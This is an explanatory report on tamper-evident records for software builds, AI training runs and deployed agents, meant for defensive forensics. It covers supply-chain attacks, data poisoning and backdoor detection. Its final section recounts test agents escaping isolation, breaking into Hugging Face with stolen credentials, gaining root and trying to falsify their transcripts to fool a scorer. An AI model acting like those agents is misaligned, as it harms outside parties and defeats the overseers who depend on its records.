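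Rebuilding cannot detect malicious code that is already in the source. In the XZ Utils attack of 2024, a trusted maintainer put a backdoor into the project's source archives, and rebuilding the program from those archives would have reproduced it. Rebuilding on a second machine also cannot detect a malicious compiler if both machines use it, because their outputs will match.

### Attestable builds

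*Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) proposes an alternative for programs that are hard to make reproducible. The platform runs the build inside a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected area that OmniLog uses for log records. Trusted code in this area fetches the source, records its hash and starts the build in an inner sandbox, which keeps the project's scripts away from the trusted code. When the build ends, the trusted code hashes the finished file, and the hardware signs a statement that links this file to the source and to the software running in the protected area.

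A program like SUNSPOT on the host machine could not swap a file inside the protected area. Users can check the statement almost immediately, without building anything themselves. Hugenroth and colleagues report that their prototype took 42 seconds to start and made builds 14% longer. This would add about 18 minutes to a two-hour build, which is a small delay, but a one-minute build would take almost two minutes, which might annoy a team that runs hundreds a day. The prototype built even the large compiler Clang without changes to its source code or build scripts.

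An attestable build shows which source went into a program, but that source may be malicious. Users of an attestable build also have to trust the hardware's maker. With a reproducible build, a sceptical user can repeat the build on a different computer. The two methods would work well together for software that many people depend on.

### TanStack, May 2026

TanStack publishes free JavaScript libraries through npm, the main public registry for such packages. One of them has more than 12.7 million downloads a week. TanStack's security advisory, which the vulnerability database OSV reproduces in OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), describes an attack on 11 May 2026. Between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The attack combined three known weaknesses:

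1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code from a separate copy of the repository. A misconfigured workflow on GitHub ran the attacker's code automatically, with access that an outsider should not have had.
2. That code planted poisoned files in the cache that TanStack's own builds used.
3. Malicious code then ran in a trusted build and read an identity token from the memory of the program that was carrying out the workflow. npm accepted the token as proof that the packages came from TanStack.

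CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that the malicious packages carried valid SLSA provenance, and calls this the first documented case on npm. The attacker did not modify the publishing workflow.

**Keeping signing secrets out of reach** would have blocked the third step. TanStack's pipeline lacked both controls that distinguish SLSA's level 3, since one run influenced another through the cache and code in the build could read the token. Valid provenance is therefore not evidence that a pipeline meets level 3. The attacker also stole a short-lived credential and needed it for only six minutes, which contradicts the claim in *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* that such credentials leave "nothing to steal".

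**Signature logs** would have given little warning. Provenance on npm goes through Sigstore, so Sigstore's log, Rekor, should hold entries for these packages that name TanStack's real repository and workflow. A monitor looking for signatures from unfamiliar sources would have missed them. Unusual timing might have triggered an alert, because most of the affected packages had released no legitimate versions since 15 March and then published two versions within minutes. But the alert would have come after the first users had installed the malware.

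If the control service had recorded every file that the release build took from the cache, and compared each file's hash with that of the genuine library, it could have revealed the poisoned files before publication. Without this comparison, the hashes would only have helped to explain the attack later.

**An independent rebuild** would also have detected the malicious packages, as long as it started with an empty cache. The packages contained a 2.3-megabyte file and an entry for a dependency that does not exist on npm, neither of which was in TanStack's source. A second machine that loaded the same poisoned cache might have produced the same packages and reported a match. An attestable build has a similar weakness if it loads a cache without measuring the contents.

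An outside security researcher raised the alarm by publishing a detailed analysis. TanStack could then identify the two workflow runs, the poisoned cache entry and the attacker's accounts, even though the attacker had renamed the copied repository to avoid detection. Much of this evidence presumably came from GitHub's records, which the attacker could not edit. According to heise's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack has admitted it was careless and is considering restricting who may propose changes.

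When users installed the packages, the malicious dependency ended its own installation with a deliberate error, so npm discarded it and left no trace in the folder where it keeps installed packages. If a machine had been sending records of the programs it ran to a log store, the store would still have held evidence of the installation. The advisory tells users to treat any machine that installed an affected version as compromised, and to review their cloud providers' audit logs for activity from that machine.

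The attack also reached Grafana Labs, a software company, on the same day. The company gave investigators from Mandiant access to its logs, and they started searching them three weeks later, on 1 June. They found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to its users. If the logs had lasted only seven days, the investigators would have had none from 11 May to search.

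## Recording an AI training run

Unlike most software builds, the training run in the thirty-day example is too expensive to repeat just to check it. Repeating it would occupy the whole cluster for another month and, even if done honestly, would probably produce slightly different weights. People who doubt a training run therefore depend much more on the records the developer made during the run, and on spot checks that redo small parts of it.

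### What to record

Many developers already use experiment trackers, programs such as Weights & Biases that collect a run's settings, error figures and model files. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) reports that these trackers typically hold only unauthenticated data, so an intruder who can write to one could change a run's history without invalidating any signature. Investigators need much of the same information, but stored with hashes in a log that the training cluster cannot change.

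| Record | What it contains | What investigators can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset manifest and order | The source and hash of every document, and the order in which the run read them | Find out whether and when the model saw a given document |
| Data filters | The hash of each filter, and how many documents it removed | Tell whether someone replaced a filter |
| Code and container | Hashes of the training code and of the container, a package with the other software it needs | Run the same program again |
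| Configuration | All settings at the start, and each later change with its step number | Explain a sudden change in the model's error |
| Random seeds | The numbers from which the program derives its random choices | Repeat the same choices |
| Hardware | The chip model, and how the workers divided up the calculations | Reproduce the rounding |
| Loss | The model's error at every step | Compare it with the error of a saved checkpoint |
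| Checkpoints | The hash and step number of each file | Detect a swapped file |
| Restarts | The time, the reason, and the hash of the checkpoint that the workers loaded | Tell whether the run continued from the right state |
| Approvals | Who approved each change, and the hash of what they approved | Tell an authorised change from an intruder's |

The log should record the order of the training data because the same documents in a different order produce different weights. Attackers can also exploit the order. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) cites earlier work in which an attacker pushed a model in a chosen direction just by rearranging its training examples.

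Training runs on large clusters restart often because machines fail frequently. Each restart loads a checkpoint file from disk, and an intruder could replace that file with a different one. The log should include the hash of the file the workers loaded, because an intruder can give the replacement the same name as the original.

As in a software build, each component should sign only what it observed. The workers report the loss, the storage server hashes each checkpoint it receives, and the approval system signs the approvals. If the workers also hash a checkpoint before sending it, a mismatch with the storage server's hash shows that the file changed on the way.

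### The record for steps 50,001 to 51,000

In the thirty-day example, the run saves its fiftieth checkpoint at the end of day 15 and the next one 7.2 hours later. A record of the steps in between could look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Record number | 51 |
| Previous record | Hash 8c1f… |
| Time | Day 16, 00:00 to 07:12 |
| Starting state | Checkpoint 50, hash 41d0… |
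| Data | Manifest b7e2…, documents 200,000,001 to 204,000,000 |
| Filters | Hash 5a93… |
| Code and container | Hashes 9f3a… and c05b… |
| Configuration | Hash 77de…, unchanged since record 41 |
| Random seed | 20817 |
| Hardware | Hash 3be8… of the list of chips and their tasks |
| Loss | 1.912 at the first step, 1.909 at the last, Merkle root e6aa… for all 1,000 figures |
| Restarts | None |
| Approvals | None required |
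| Final state | Checkpoint 51, hash d29c… |
| Signature | Made with the control service's key for record 51 |

An auditor can check record 51 against record 50 without running any training. Record 50 should have the hash 8c1f… and end in state 41d0…, where record 51 starts. The last document in record 50 should be number 200,000,000. If an intruder later changes anything in record 51, the hash of record 51 will no longer match the one stored in record 52.

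The workers should send each loss figure to the log store as soon as its step ends, because waiting until the end of the segment would leave a tamper window of up to 7.2 hours. Record 51 then ties the 1,000 figures together.

This is also the first record in the run that investigators cannot assume is true, because they place the earliest plausible compromise at the end of day 15. An intruder with root on the workers could have switched the data at step 50,001 and still reported b7e2… as the manifest, and every check in the previous paragraphs would have passed.

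### Storing the model or only its hash

Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording much more about each step, including the weights before and after the update, the gradients (the corrections that training computes for each weight), the optimiser's internal state, the settings, the loss, the random seeds and the batch of data. They expect this to cause "major storage bottlenecks" and call for research into a method that scales.

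To estimate the size of the bottleneck, suppose the model has a trillion parameters and its state takes 14 bytes for each: 2 for the working copy of the weight, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages the optimiser keeps. One copy of the state is then 14 terabytes.

| What the developer keeps | Size for the whole run |
|---|---|
| The state after each of 100,000 steps | 1.4 exabytes |
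| The state at each of 100 checkpoints | 1.4 petabytes |
| A 32-byte hash of the state after each step | 3.2 megabytes |
| A 32-byte hash of each checkpoint | 3.2 kilobytes |

Storing 1.4 exabytes would take about 47,000 drives of 30 terabytes each, and the cluster would have to write 540 gigabytes per second for a month. Storing the gradients too would increase both figures. The checkpoints alone would fit on 47 drives, and the hashes would fit on almost any storage device.

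Computing a hash for every step means reading all 14 terabytes of state each time. If 1,000 workers share the job and a processor core hashes 2 gigabytes per second, each worker needs 7 seconds on one core or about 1 second on eight. A step lasts 26 seconds, so this is feasible, although the workers must first copy the state out of the chips' memory.

A developer who keeps only the hash of a state cannot restart training from it, measure the model's error, or search the model for a backdoor. The hash is useful only for checking whether a file produced later is the missing state. It doesn't show how close a wrong file is, because changing even one bit of the state produces an unrelated hash. A copy made in good faith but with a tiny rounding difference therefore fails the check just as a different model would.

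The sensible compromise is to keep all 100 checkpoints and a hash for every step. To recover the state at step 50,400, investigators would load checkpoint 50 and rerun 400 steps, which takes about 3 hours on the cluster. They could then check the result against the stored hash, but this works only if the hardware produces exactly the same values both times.

### Records of the data

For training data, Banerjee and Aarne propose measures that are closer to ordinary practice. They want developers to log every modification, filter and transformation, so that investigators who later find poisoned data can tell which step introduced it or let it through. They also want developers to keep the data in storage that nobody can overwrite, with copies in several regions, to require more than one person to approve a change, and to periodically hash the data again to check it.

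Rehashing a training corpus takes little compute. A corpus of 100 trillion tokens at about 4 bytes each is 400 terabytes, which 100 processor cores could hash in a little over half an hour if the drives can supply the data fast enough.

For text from the web, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the address and the time of the download. For synthetic data, the log should name the AI model that generated it. A model trained on another model's output can pick up a trait of that model even if the text has nothing to do with the trait. This effect, called subliminal learning, occurs only if both models derive from the same base model. A developer who discovers a problem in one model therefore needs to know which others were trained on its output.

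Data bought from contractors is harder to verify. A contractor can sign a file, but the signature does not show how its staff produced the contents. Banerjee and Aarne list this as an open problem, along with integrity checks during training. A model in training changes every few seconds, so it has no fixed hash to check against, as a deployed model does for anyone with access. They think a promising answer is to make training runs that an auditor can repeat exactly. They also admit that many of these measures slow engineers down, and that companies will not adopt them without tools that make them easier to use.

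### Atlas and model signing

Atlas, a prototype from Intel Labs, automates much of this record-keeping. A program that runs alongside the pipeline hashes the inputs and outputs of each stage, such as data preparation or training. The pipeline's code runs in a trusted execution environment, which signs a statement at the end of each stage. The statement includes the hashes of the statements for its inputs, so a user can trace a finished model back through each stage to its datasets. A modified version of Rekor, the public signature log, stores the statements.

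Spoczynski and colleagues report that Atlas slowed training by less than 8% in every test. In *Building Trust in AI*, an Intel Labs blog post, they put the delay at 6% to 8%, including signing, log updates and hardware attestation. An 8% delay would add 2.4 days to the thirty-day run. But they tested Atlas on two small fine-tuning jobs, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. One used the language model BERT, and the other used a search-ranking program built on models of about 2 billion parameters. These figures are weak evidence of how much Atlas would slow a trillion-parameter run on a thousand workers.

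Atlas also has a gap in checking what runs on the graphics processors (GPUs), where most of the training happens, because support for such checks was still poor. It does protect data moving between the main processor and the GPUs. Spoczynski and colleagues left training across many machines to future work. Users must trust whoever operates the log. Atlas remains a proof of concept, and neither account of it mentions a company using it in production.

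The Open Source Security Foundation's Model Signing project signs only finished model files, so that someone who downloads a model can check that it is the one the publisher released. Spoczynski and colleagues call it a crucial building block, but say that tracing a model's whole history requires other tools too. Signing should take very little compute, since the publisher hashes the files once. At 2 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model is 2 terabytes, which 100 cores could hash in 10 seconds. SLSA's build records were also beginning to see some use for fine-tuning when Atlas appeared in early 2025.

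Checking a model's signature would reveal that someone had swapped the file on a download site, but not what happened during training, for the same reason that SolarWinds' valid signature did not reveal SUNBURST.

### Why a hash does not show that a step was correct

Record 51 contains a starting state, a list of documents and a final state. The hashes would reveal any later change to these, but they do not prove that training on those documents turns the first state into the second.

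*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a design that lets customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model check the provider's work. The provider divides the training into blocks and hashes the data at the edges of each. A customer picks some blocks and recomputes them in a trusted execution environment. Matching hashes show that nobody has tampered with the recorded data. A separate comparison of the recorded and recomputed numbers, with some tolerance for rounding, shows whether the provider did the calculation it claimed.

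### Redoing parts of the run

An auditor could in principle redo the entire run, but Choi and colleagues consider this hopeless as a routine check because a government would need as much computing power as all the AI developers combined. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to redo or test only small parts of a run.

#### Snapshots of the weights

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that AI chips save snapshots of the weights at random times. The chip keeps the snapshot's hash or sends it to an inspector's server, which must acknowledge it. The developer must later account for the snapshots with a training transcript of the data, settings and checkpoints. The inspector reruns selected segments of the training to test whether the transcript is genuine.

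The chip takes the snapshots whether or not the developer has declared the run, so they do not rely on accurate reports from the training program. But the scheme requires chips with this function, and inspectors have to trust that the developer has not tampered with the chips. It is also useless if the developer has deleted the checkpoints. Shavit notes that each checkpoint can take up terabytes and should include the optimiser's state, because the weights alone are not enough to continue the training.

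#### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues developed cheaper tests for such transcripts. Their method has four parts:

1. Before training, the developer computes a random seed from the dataset: s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r). H is a hash function, each d is a document, ∘ joins the values together, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data.
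2. For a sample of documents, the auditor measures how well each checkpoint has memorised them. Memorisation is the average loss on text the model has not seen, minus the loss on the document.
3. The auditor looks for unusually large changes in the weights between one checkpoint and the next.
4. The auditor retrains suspicious segments and measures how far the result is from the reported checkpoint, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

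The seed prevents a developer from making up a more acceptable dataset after training. Changing even one bit of one document produces a completely different training order, which the checkpoints will not match. The memorisation test works because memorisation of a document is strongest just after the model trains on it. If the developer claims that the model saw certain documents between checkpoints 50 and 51, memorisation of those documents should rise sharply at checkpoint 51.

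Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, training a 124-million-parameter version for 18,000 steps and saving a checkpoint every 1,000. When they joined the first half of one run to the second half of another, the weights jumped at the join. When they hid a jump by inventing intermediate checkpoints, those checkpoints had not memorised the right documents. They also added undeclared data to a single segment. The memorisation test missed this because an auditor cannot test undeclared documents, but the weights moved further than usual and retraining confirmed the discrepancy. Adding 5% computer code, a different kind of text from the rest, was enough for the change to be detected.

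The new tests take 1.3% as much computation as the original training when the auditor samples 1% of the data. This would be about 9 hours of the cluster's time in the thirty-day example, plus the retraining.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge serious gaps in the method. It does not detect small additions of data or small direct changes to the weights, either of which can be enough to insert a backdoor. It does not work for reinforcement learning, where the model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the data from those attempts does not exist before training and so cannot be hashed in advance. The auditor also needs access to the developer's data, code and weights.

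#### Choosing the segments

The thirty-day run has 100 segments of 1,000 steps. Suppose the auditor retrains five segments chosen at random, which takes 36 hours on the whole cluster. If the intruder used the wrong data in all 40 segments after day 18, the auditor has a 93% chance of picking at least one. If the intruder changed only one segment, the chance is 5%. Tests that need less compute are therefore useful mainly for choosing which segments to retrain.

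The auditor should choose which five segments to audit only after the developer's checkpoint hashes are in the log store. Otherwise, the developer could run those five honestly and fake the rest, or replace checkpoints after learning the choice.

#### Checking single steps

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) describes Proof-of-Training-Steps, a method meant to catch a backdoor during training. The trainer performs one step and reports the new weights. The auditor repeats the step from the same starting weights and the declared data but updates only the model's last layers, then compares those layers with the trainer's. If the distance between them is greater than an honest repetition would produce, the auditor rejects the step.

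Updating only the last layers makes the check up to three times as fast as the training step. Seddik and colleagues tested it on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. On three of them, checking only the output layer revealed a false batch when about 10% of its samples were poisoned. On the fourth, Llama 3.2-1B, this worked only when 50% were poisoned, although including a few more layers improved detection. Poisoning 10% of the samples was already enough to make Llama refuse 56% of requests containing the trigger, with a margin of error of about 31 percentage points.

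A patient attacker could stay far below 10%. In a batch of 10 million tokens, one poisoned document of 1,150 tokens is about 0.01%, and Anthropic's result suggests that 250 such documents over the whole run might be enough. The experiments also covered only fine-tuning on one type of GPU, and the auditor needs the same hardware as the trainer.

Checking every step would take about 30% as much computing as the training, or nine days of cluster time in the example. The auditor can check a random selection instead, but has to do so during the run or have the developer save the states from before and after each selected step. Each state takes up 14 terabytes, so the developer won't keep them unless asked to.

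### When honest computers disagree

All these checks repeat a computation and compare the results, but AI chips do not always give the same result twice. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the format cannot represent, so the computer rounds it to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

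Different chips also add numbers differently. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short lists of numbers on two NVIDIA GPUs. The A100 gave the correct result, 0.0020, and the L40S gave 0. Over thousands of training steps, such differences can grow into visibly different weights.

An auditor can allow for this by accepting small differences, as most of the methods above do. But an attacker can then hide a small change inside the tolerance, and Badash and colleagues warn that nobody has shown such tolerances to be safe against deliberate attack. A developer can instead switch off the features that make results vary, which often slows training considerably. In another method, the trainer rounds intermediate results and saves the rounding decisions for the auditor to follow, but this takes a lot of storage.

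Hawkeye avoids this overhead by simulating the GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor. Badash and colleagues worked out by experiment how several NVIDIA chips order and round their additions, and built the simulator to do the same. Matrix multiplication is the basic operation in training, and the simulator matched the GPU bit for bit in 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. The trainer does not have to change anything, and the auditor only needs to know which GPU the trainer used. However, the simulator is slow, and Badash and colleagues have not yet built it into a complete model or dealt with training across many machines.

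Progress has been faster for inference, the use of a finished model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that an auditor can reproduce a model's outputs exactly on NVIDIA hardware if the operator has recorded details such as the chip model. The software must also avoid operations that let parallel calculations add to the same number in whatever order they finish. This is a good reason to log the hardware and its layout during training too, since a later method may be able to use these details and nobody can reconstruct them afterwards.

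A mismatch could also come from a faulty chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites studies that found between one and thirty random memory errors per billion hours of device operation. A cluster of 8,000 chips runs for 5.8 million chip-hours in 30 days, so even at the higher rate, the chance of any error is only about one in six. An auditor who finds a mismatch can repeat the calculation, and should be suspicious if the mismatch remains.

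### Four attacks on the training run

The record set in this section would expose some attacks and miss others, even if the log store worked perfectly.

| Attack | Does the log expose it? | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped checkpoint | Yes | The store received the genuine file's hash first, and someone compares it |
| Unlogged fine-tuning | Only if the altered model appears somewhere | Someone compares the released file with the run's last recorded hash |
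| Altered data filter | Yes, if someone replaced the filter | The log contains the hash of the filter that ran, and someone compares it with the approved one |
| Poisoned public data | No | Nothing in the record is false |

#### A swapped checkpoint

Suppose the intruder replaces the file for checkpoint 50 with a backdoored version on day 20. Comparing the file's hash with the one from day 15 reveals the swap even if the intruder changed only one weight, a change that no retraining test would detect.

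The hash doesn't help if the intruder altered the model before the workers hashed it, because the store then has the correct hash of a bad file. To detect the change, an auditor would have to retrain from checkpoint 49, and a small enough change could be indistinguishable from rounding error.

#### An unlogged fine-tuning run

After training ends on day 30, an insider fine-tunes the model for a few hours on secret data, with logging turned off, and releases the result in place of the original. The training log is complete and correct up to step 100,000, but the released file's hash differs from that of checkpoint 100, which exposes the substitution.

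Developers nearly always change a model between training and release, for example by fine-tuning it to follow instructions or compressing it to run faster. Each change alters the hash, so the comparison works only if every legitimate change has its own record with the hashes before and after. The comparison can then show whether the released file connects to the chain.

If the insider keeps the altered model private, investigators have no file to compare. The log will not show a run that never wrote to it, so they need other records, such as the scheduler's list of jobs or the cluster's electricity use. Shavit's snapshots would help, because the chips would hold the hash of a model that the developer could not account for.

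#### An altered data filter

An insider could replace the program that removes poisoned documents with a weaker one and keep the same version number. The change would not show up in a log that contains only version numbers, but someone could detect it by comparing a logged hash of the program and its model with the approved hash.

Banerjee and Aarne also describe a subtler attack, in which the insider tampers with the filter while colleagues are still developing it. The company then approves the weakened filter, so its hash is correct. To detect this, they suggest planting canaries, which are known malicious samples that a working filter should catch. If the weakened filter misses 20% of such samples, 20 canaries have a 99% chance of revealing it.

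Canaries are less effective at detecting a filter that has been weakened only slightly. Suppose the genuine filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents and the weak one 99%, which lets through ten times as many. With 300 canaries, the weak filter would miss at least one 95% of the time, but the genuine filter would also miss at least one 26% of the time. The developer would need thousands of canaries to tell them apart reliably. An insider could also make the filter overlook only one kind of poison, and canaries of other kinds would never reveal it.

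#### Poisoned public data

If an outsider puts poisoned documents on public websites and the developer downloads them, a perfect log would contain nothing false, as in the DeepSeek case. An auditor who retrains the model would also confirm every step, because the auditor uses the same poisoned data.

Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even if a filter caught 99% of poisoned text, an attacker could succeed by planting only 29 million tokens, or 0.000029% of the corpus. At 1,150 tokens per document, this is about 25,000 documents, of which 250 would get through.

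If someone later identifies the poisoned websites, the manifest shows at which steps the run used them, but the developer will probably not find a clean checkpoint. When 250 documents are scattered at random over 100,000 steps, the first one appears after about 400 steps on average. Even checkpoint 1, saved at step 1,000, has only an 8% chance of preceding all of them. The developer would know exactly which documents to remove but would have to restart training almost from the beginning.

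## Recording deployed models and AI agents

A developer who can trace a finished model back to its training data still has to show that the same model is answering users. Comparing files is not enough, because a service also depends on instructions and filters that its operators can change in minutes without altering the model.

### From the approved model to the running service

| Record | What it should contain | Who should sign it |
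|---|---|---|
| Release approval | The hash of the approved weights, the evaluation results behind the decision, and who approved it | The approval system |
| Served weights | The hash that each server computed when it loaded the model, and the time | The server, preferably with a key in its hardware |
| System prompt | The hash of the standing instructions that precede every conversation | The service that adds them |
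| Safeguard settings | The version and threshold of each filter, and the customers for whom it is off | The service that runs the filters |
| Access changes | Who gained or lost the right to change any of these | The identity service |

A deployed model's behavior can depend as much on its prompt and safeguards as on its weights. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face describes a new test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and system prompt from OpenAI's public products. The results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in reassuring its customers. Still, an investigator who knows only the hash of the weights knows little about how a service behaved on a given day.

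Suppose the company in the thirty-day example releases its model, and an engineer later switches off one filter for one customer from 14:05 to 14:45. Every server still reports the approved weights. The change appears only in the record of safeguard settings, which the engineer can delete if it is stored only on a server they administer.

The service could also combine the weights' hash, the prompt and the settings into a single 32-byte hash and attach it to its record of each answer. At two million answers a day, these hashes would take up 64 megabytes daily. Investigators could use them to list every answer the service gave with the filter off.

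Such a list would also help after someone discovers a bad model. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a developer who finds a backdoor in its coding agent only after millions of software engineers have used the agent for months. By then nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code, and the users have to rewrite years of software. If they had kept the 32 bytes with each piece of code, they would at least know which pieces the bad model wrote.

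### Checking the served weights

The program that loads the model should hash the weights as it reads them. Hashing the model file on the server's disk is simpler, but the chips use a copy in their own memory. If operators compress the model before serving it, that step needs its own record, like any other change after training.

An intruder with root on the server can replace the loading program with one that always reports the approved hash. Hardware attestation makes this harder by having a chip vouch for the software:

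1. The chip's maker installs a private key in each chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the chip hashes each layer of software before it runs, and stores the results where later software can add to them but not change them.
3. The loading program, which the chip has now hashed, hashes the weights and adds the result.
4. A verifier sends a new random number, and the chip signs it together with the stored hashes. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer.
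5. The verifier checks the maker's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the approved software and weights.

This assumes that the maker is honest, that nobody has extracted a key from a chip, and that the approved software has no flaw that would let an intruder take it over after the chip has hashed it. The graphics processors also need attestation, since they do most of the computation, but support for this was still poor when Intel Labs tested Atlas. The verifier must also confirm that the server answering users is the one that passed the check. The server can show this by creating its encryption key pair inside the protected software and including the public key in the signed statement.

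Apple has used attestation in a public AI service, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. Apple's devices send requests only to servers that attest to running software listed in a public append-only log. Apple designed this mainly to protect users' data, but a developer could list the hashes of approved weights in the same way.

An auditor who distrusts the hardware can rerun a sample of past requests on the approved model and compare the outputs. If the operator secretly used another model for one request in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those requests. The sample would probably miss a substitution aimed at a single small customer.

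### Agents with access to their own machines

An AI agent usually runs its commands in a container or a virtual machine, and it may have full control there from its first command. If it does, the machine's logs are open to tampering by the agent from the start, so they are no more reliable than the agent's own account of what it did.

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, asks agents to exploit flaws in software, and many of these agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings from six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for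 Redwood Research. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied clearly expressed interest in falsifying their own records, because they believed that an automated scorer would read the transcript of each run. Some realised that they could edit or delete the logs inside their containers, but correctly concluded that these were not the authoritative copy. A logger just outside the container might not have been safe either. According to OpenAI, two agents separately gained root access to the virtual machine around their test environment on 9 July.

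The records therefore have to come from systems that the agent uses but does not run on.

| Recording point | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model server | Everything the model wrote, including each command it requested | What happened when the command ran |
| Tool gateway, which passes requests to tools and returns the results | The request, the result, the time and the agent's identity | Whether a machine under the agent's control really produced that result |
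| Network edge | Destinations, times and amounts of data | Encrypted contents, and which agent sent traffic through a shared server |
| Identity service | Which agent received which credential, and when somebody used it | Who used a shared or stolen credential |

OpenAI's test environment had weaknesses at two of these points. Many workloads used the same credential for Artifactory, the server from which agents installed software packages, so log entries under that credential could not show which agent had acted. The agents also reached the internet through Artifactory, so a record at the network edge would have listed Artifactory as the source. After agents used the shared credential to gain administrator rights, OpenAI stopped giving it to new workloads on 5 and 6 July, a few days before the attack. It has since removed Artifactory from this environment.

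Investigators should give an agent's admissions more weight than its denials. The agents' written reasoning was very useful in July. OpenAI reports that the agents were highly explicit in it about their attempts to deceive, and Wijk and colleagues found that they did not seem interested in manipulating it. The agents apparently assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning, and an agent that expected investigators to read it might write something else.

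The agents' descriptions for other readers were less reliable. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. An AI system that later summarised the episode for Wijk and colleagues did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive.

### Who held the records of the July attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. When Hugging Face published the disclosure, it knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not which model the system used.

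Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives the fuller account. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of the detail came from the agents' own logs. The agents had taken over a code-testing machine rented by a customer of the cloud provider Modal, and directed the attack from there. Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs from that machine while stopping the attack.

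The agents had root on the machine, so these logs would be weak evidence by themselves. Hugging Face matched them with records from its own processing nodes and API, and an outsider's false log would have had to agree with those records. But the agents had also gained root on at least one of Hugging Face's nodes, so they may have been able to alter some of its records too.

| Record | Who held it | What it contributed | What was missing |
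|---|---|---|---|
| Platform logs | Hugging Face | Confirmation that commands had reached its systems | Any stated protection against alteration |
| Agents' logs on the rented machine | A Modal customer, then Hugging Face | The commands behind the attack | The logs that Hugging Face did not recover |
| About 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI | Each agent's actions and reasoning | Times of individual actions, and small stretches of most runs |
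| Copy of the message board | OpenAI | More than 70,000 messages and files | Messages sent by other routes |
| Files left in public repositories | Hosting services, and outsiders who copied them | A partial check that needs neither company's help | Most of the attack |

No single log identified the attacker, but OpenAI and Hugging Face could connect their findings because each had kept records that the other could recognise. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual use of identities connected with Artifactory. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. Hugging Face had also independently found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory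 server and the same outside account.

Outsiders found further evidence. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an article contributed by an outside threat-intelligence team, lists 544 objects from two public repositories that the agents had used for storage. The team retrieved 510 of them, which had been uploaded over 8 hours and 36 minutes of an attack that lasted about 108 hours. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* used only public information to describe previously unreported agent behaviour, including attempts to remove traces.

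#### Were the records altered?

Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had made the record of a command differ from what happened. All were small, obvious tests. In one, the record shows a command printing a different word from the one it should have printed. They could not rule out subtler cases, but they would have expected to see attempts of intermediate difficulty if agents had gone much further.

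OpenAI, by contrast, reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. It may have meant logs other than the transcripts it gave to METR, but Wijk and colleagues thought a scorer would have used transcripts like the ones they received. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and neither report explains the difference.

Other gaps probably had innocent causes. The test machines sometimes restarted from an earlier state, which wiped recent activity from the transcripts. Some transcripts also seem to end early. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. OpenAI said it could not determine when every action happened with the computing power and time available, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones.

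The message board is harder to rely on. OpenAI made its copy of the board on 20 July, but agents had obtained the key for creating administrator credentials on 13 July and had taken over more of the infrastructure by the 19th. No entry in the copy meets the definition of a last trustworthy record, because nobody can show that any entry was out of the agents' reach before the 13th. Wijk and colleagues consider significant changes unlikely, since the agents they saw trying to delete messages all failed and had little reason to try.

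They also chose 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. From this they concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. The comparison could not reveal deleted messages, though, because the sample came only from messages that remained.

Neither OpenAI's report nor Hugging Face's first disclosure says whether either company had protected its logs from alteration. The investigators had no access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they could not check whether its logs were protected.

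#### Reading what the logs contained

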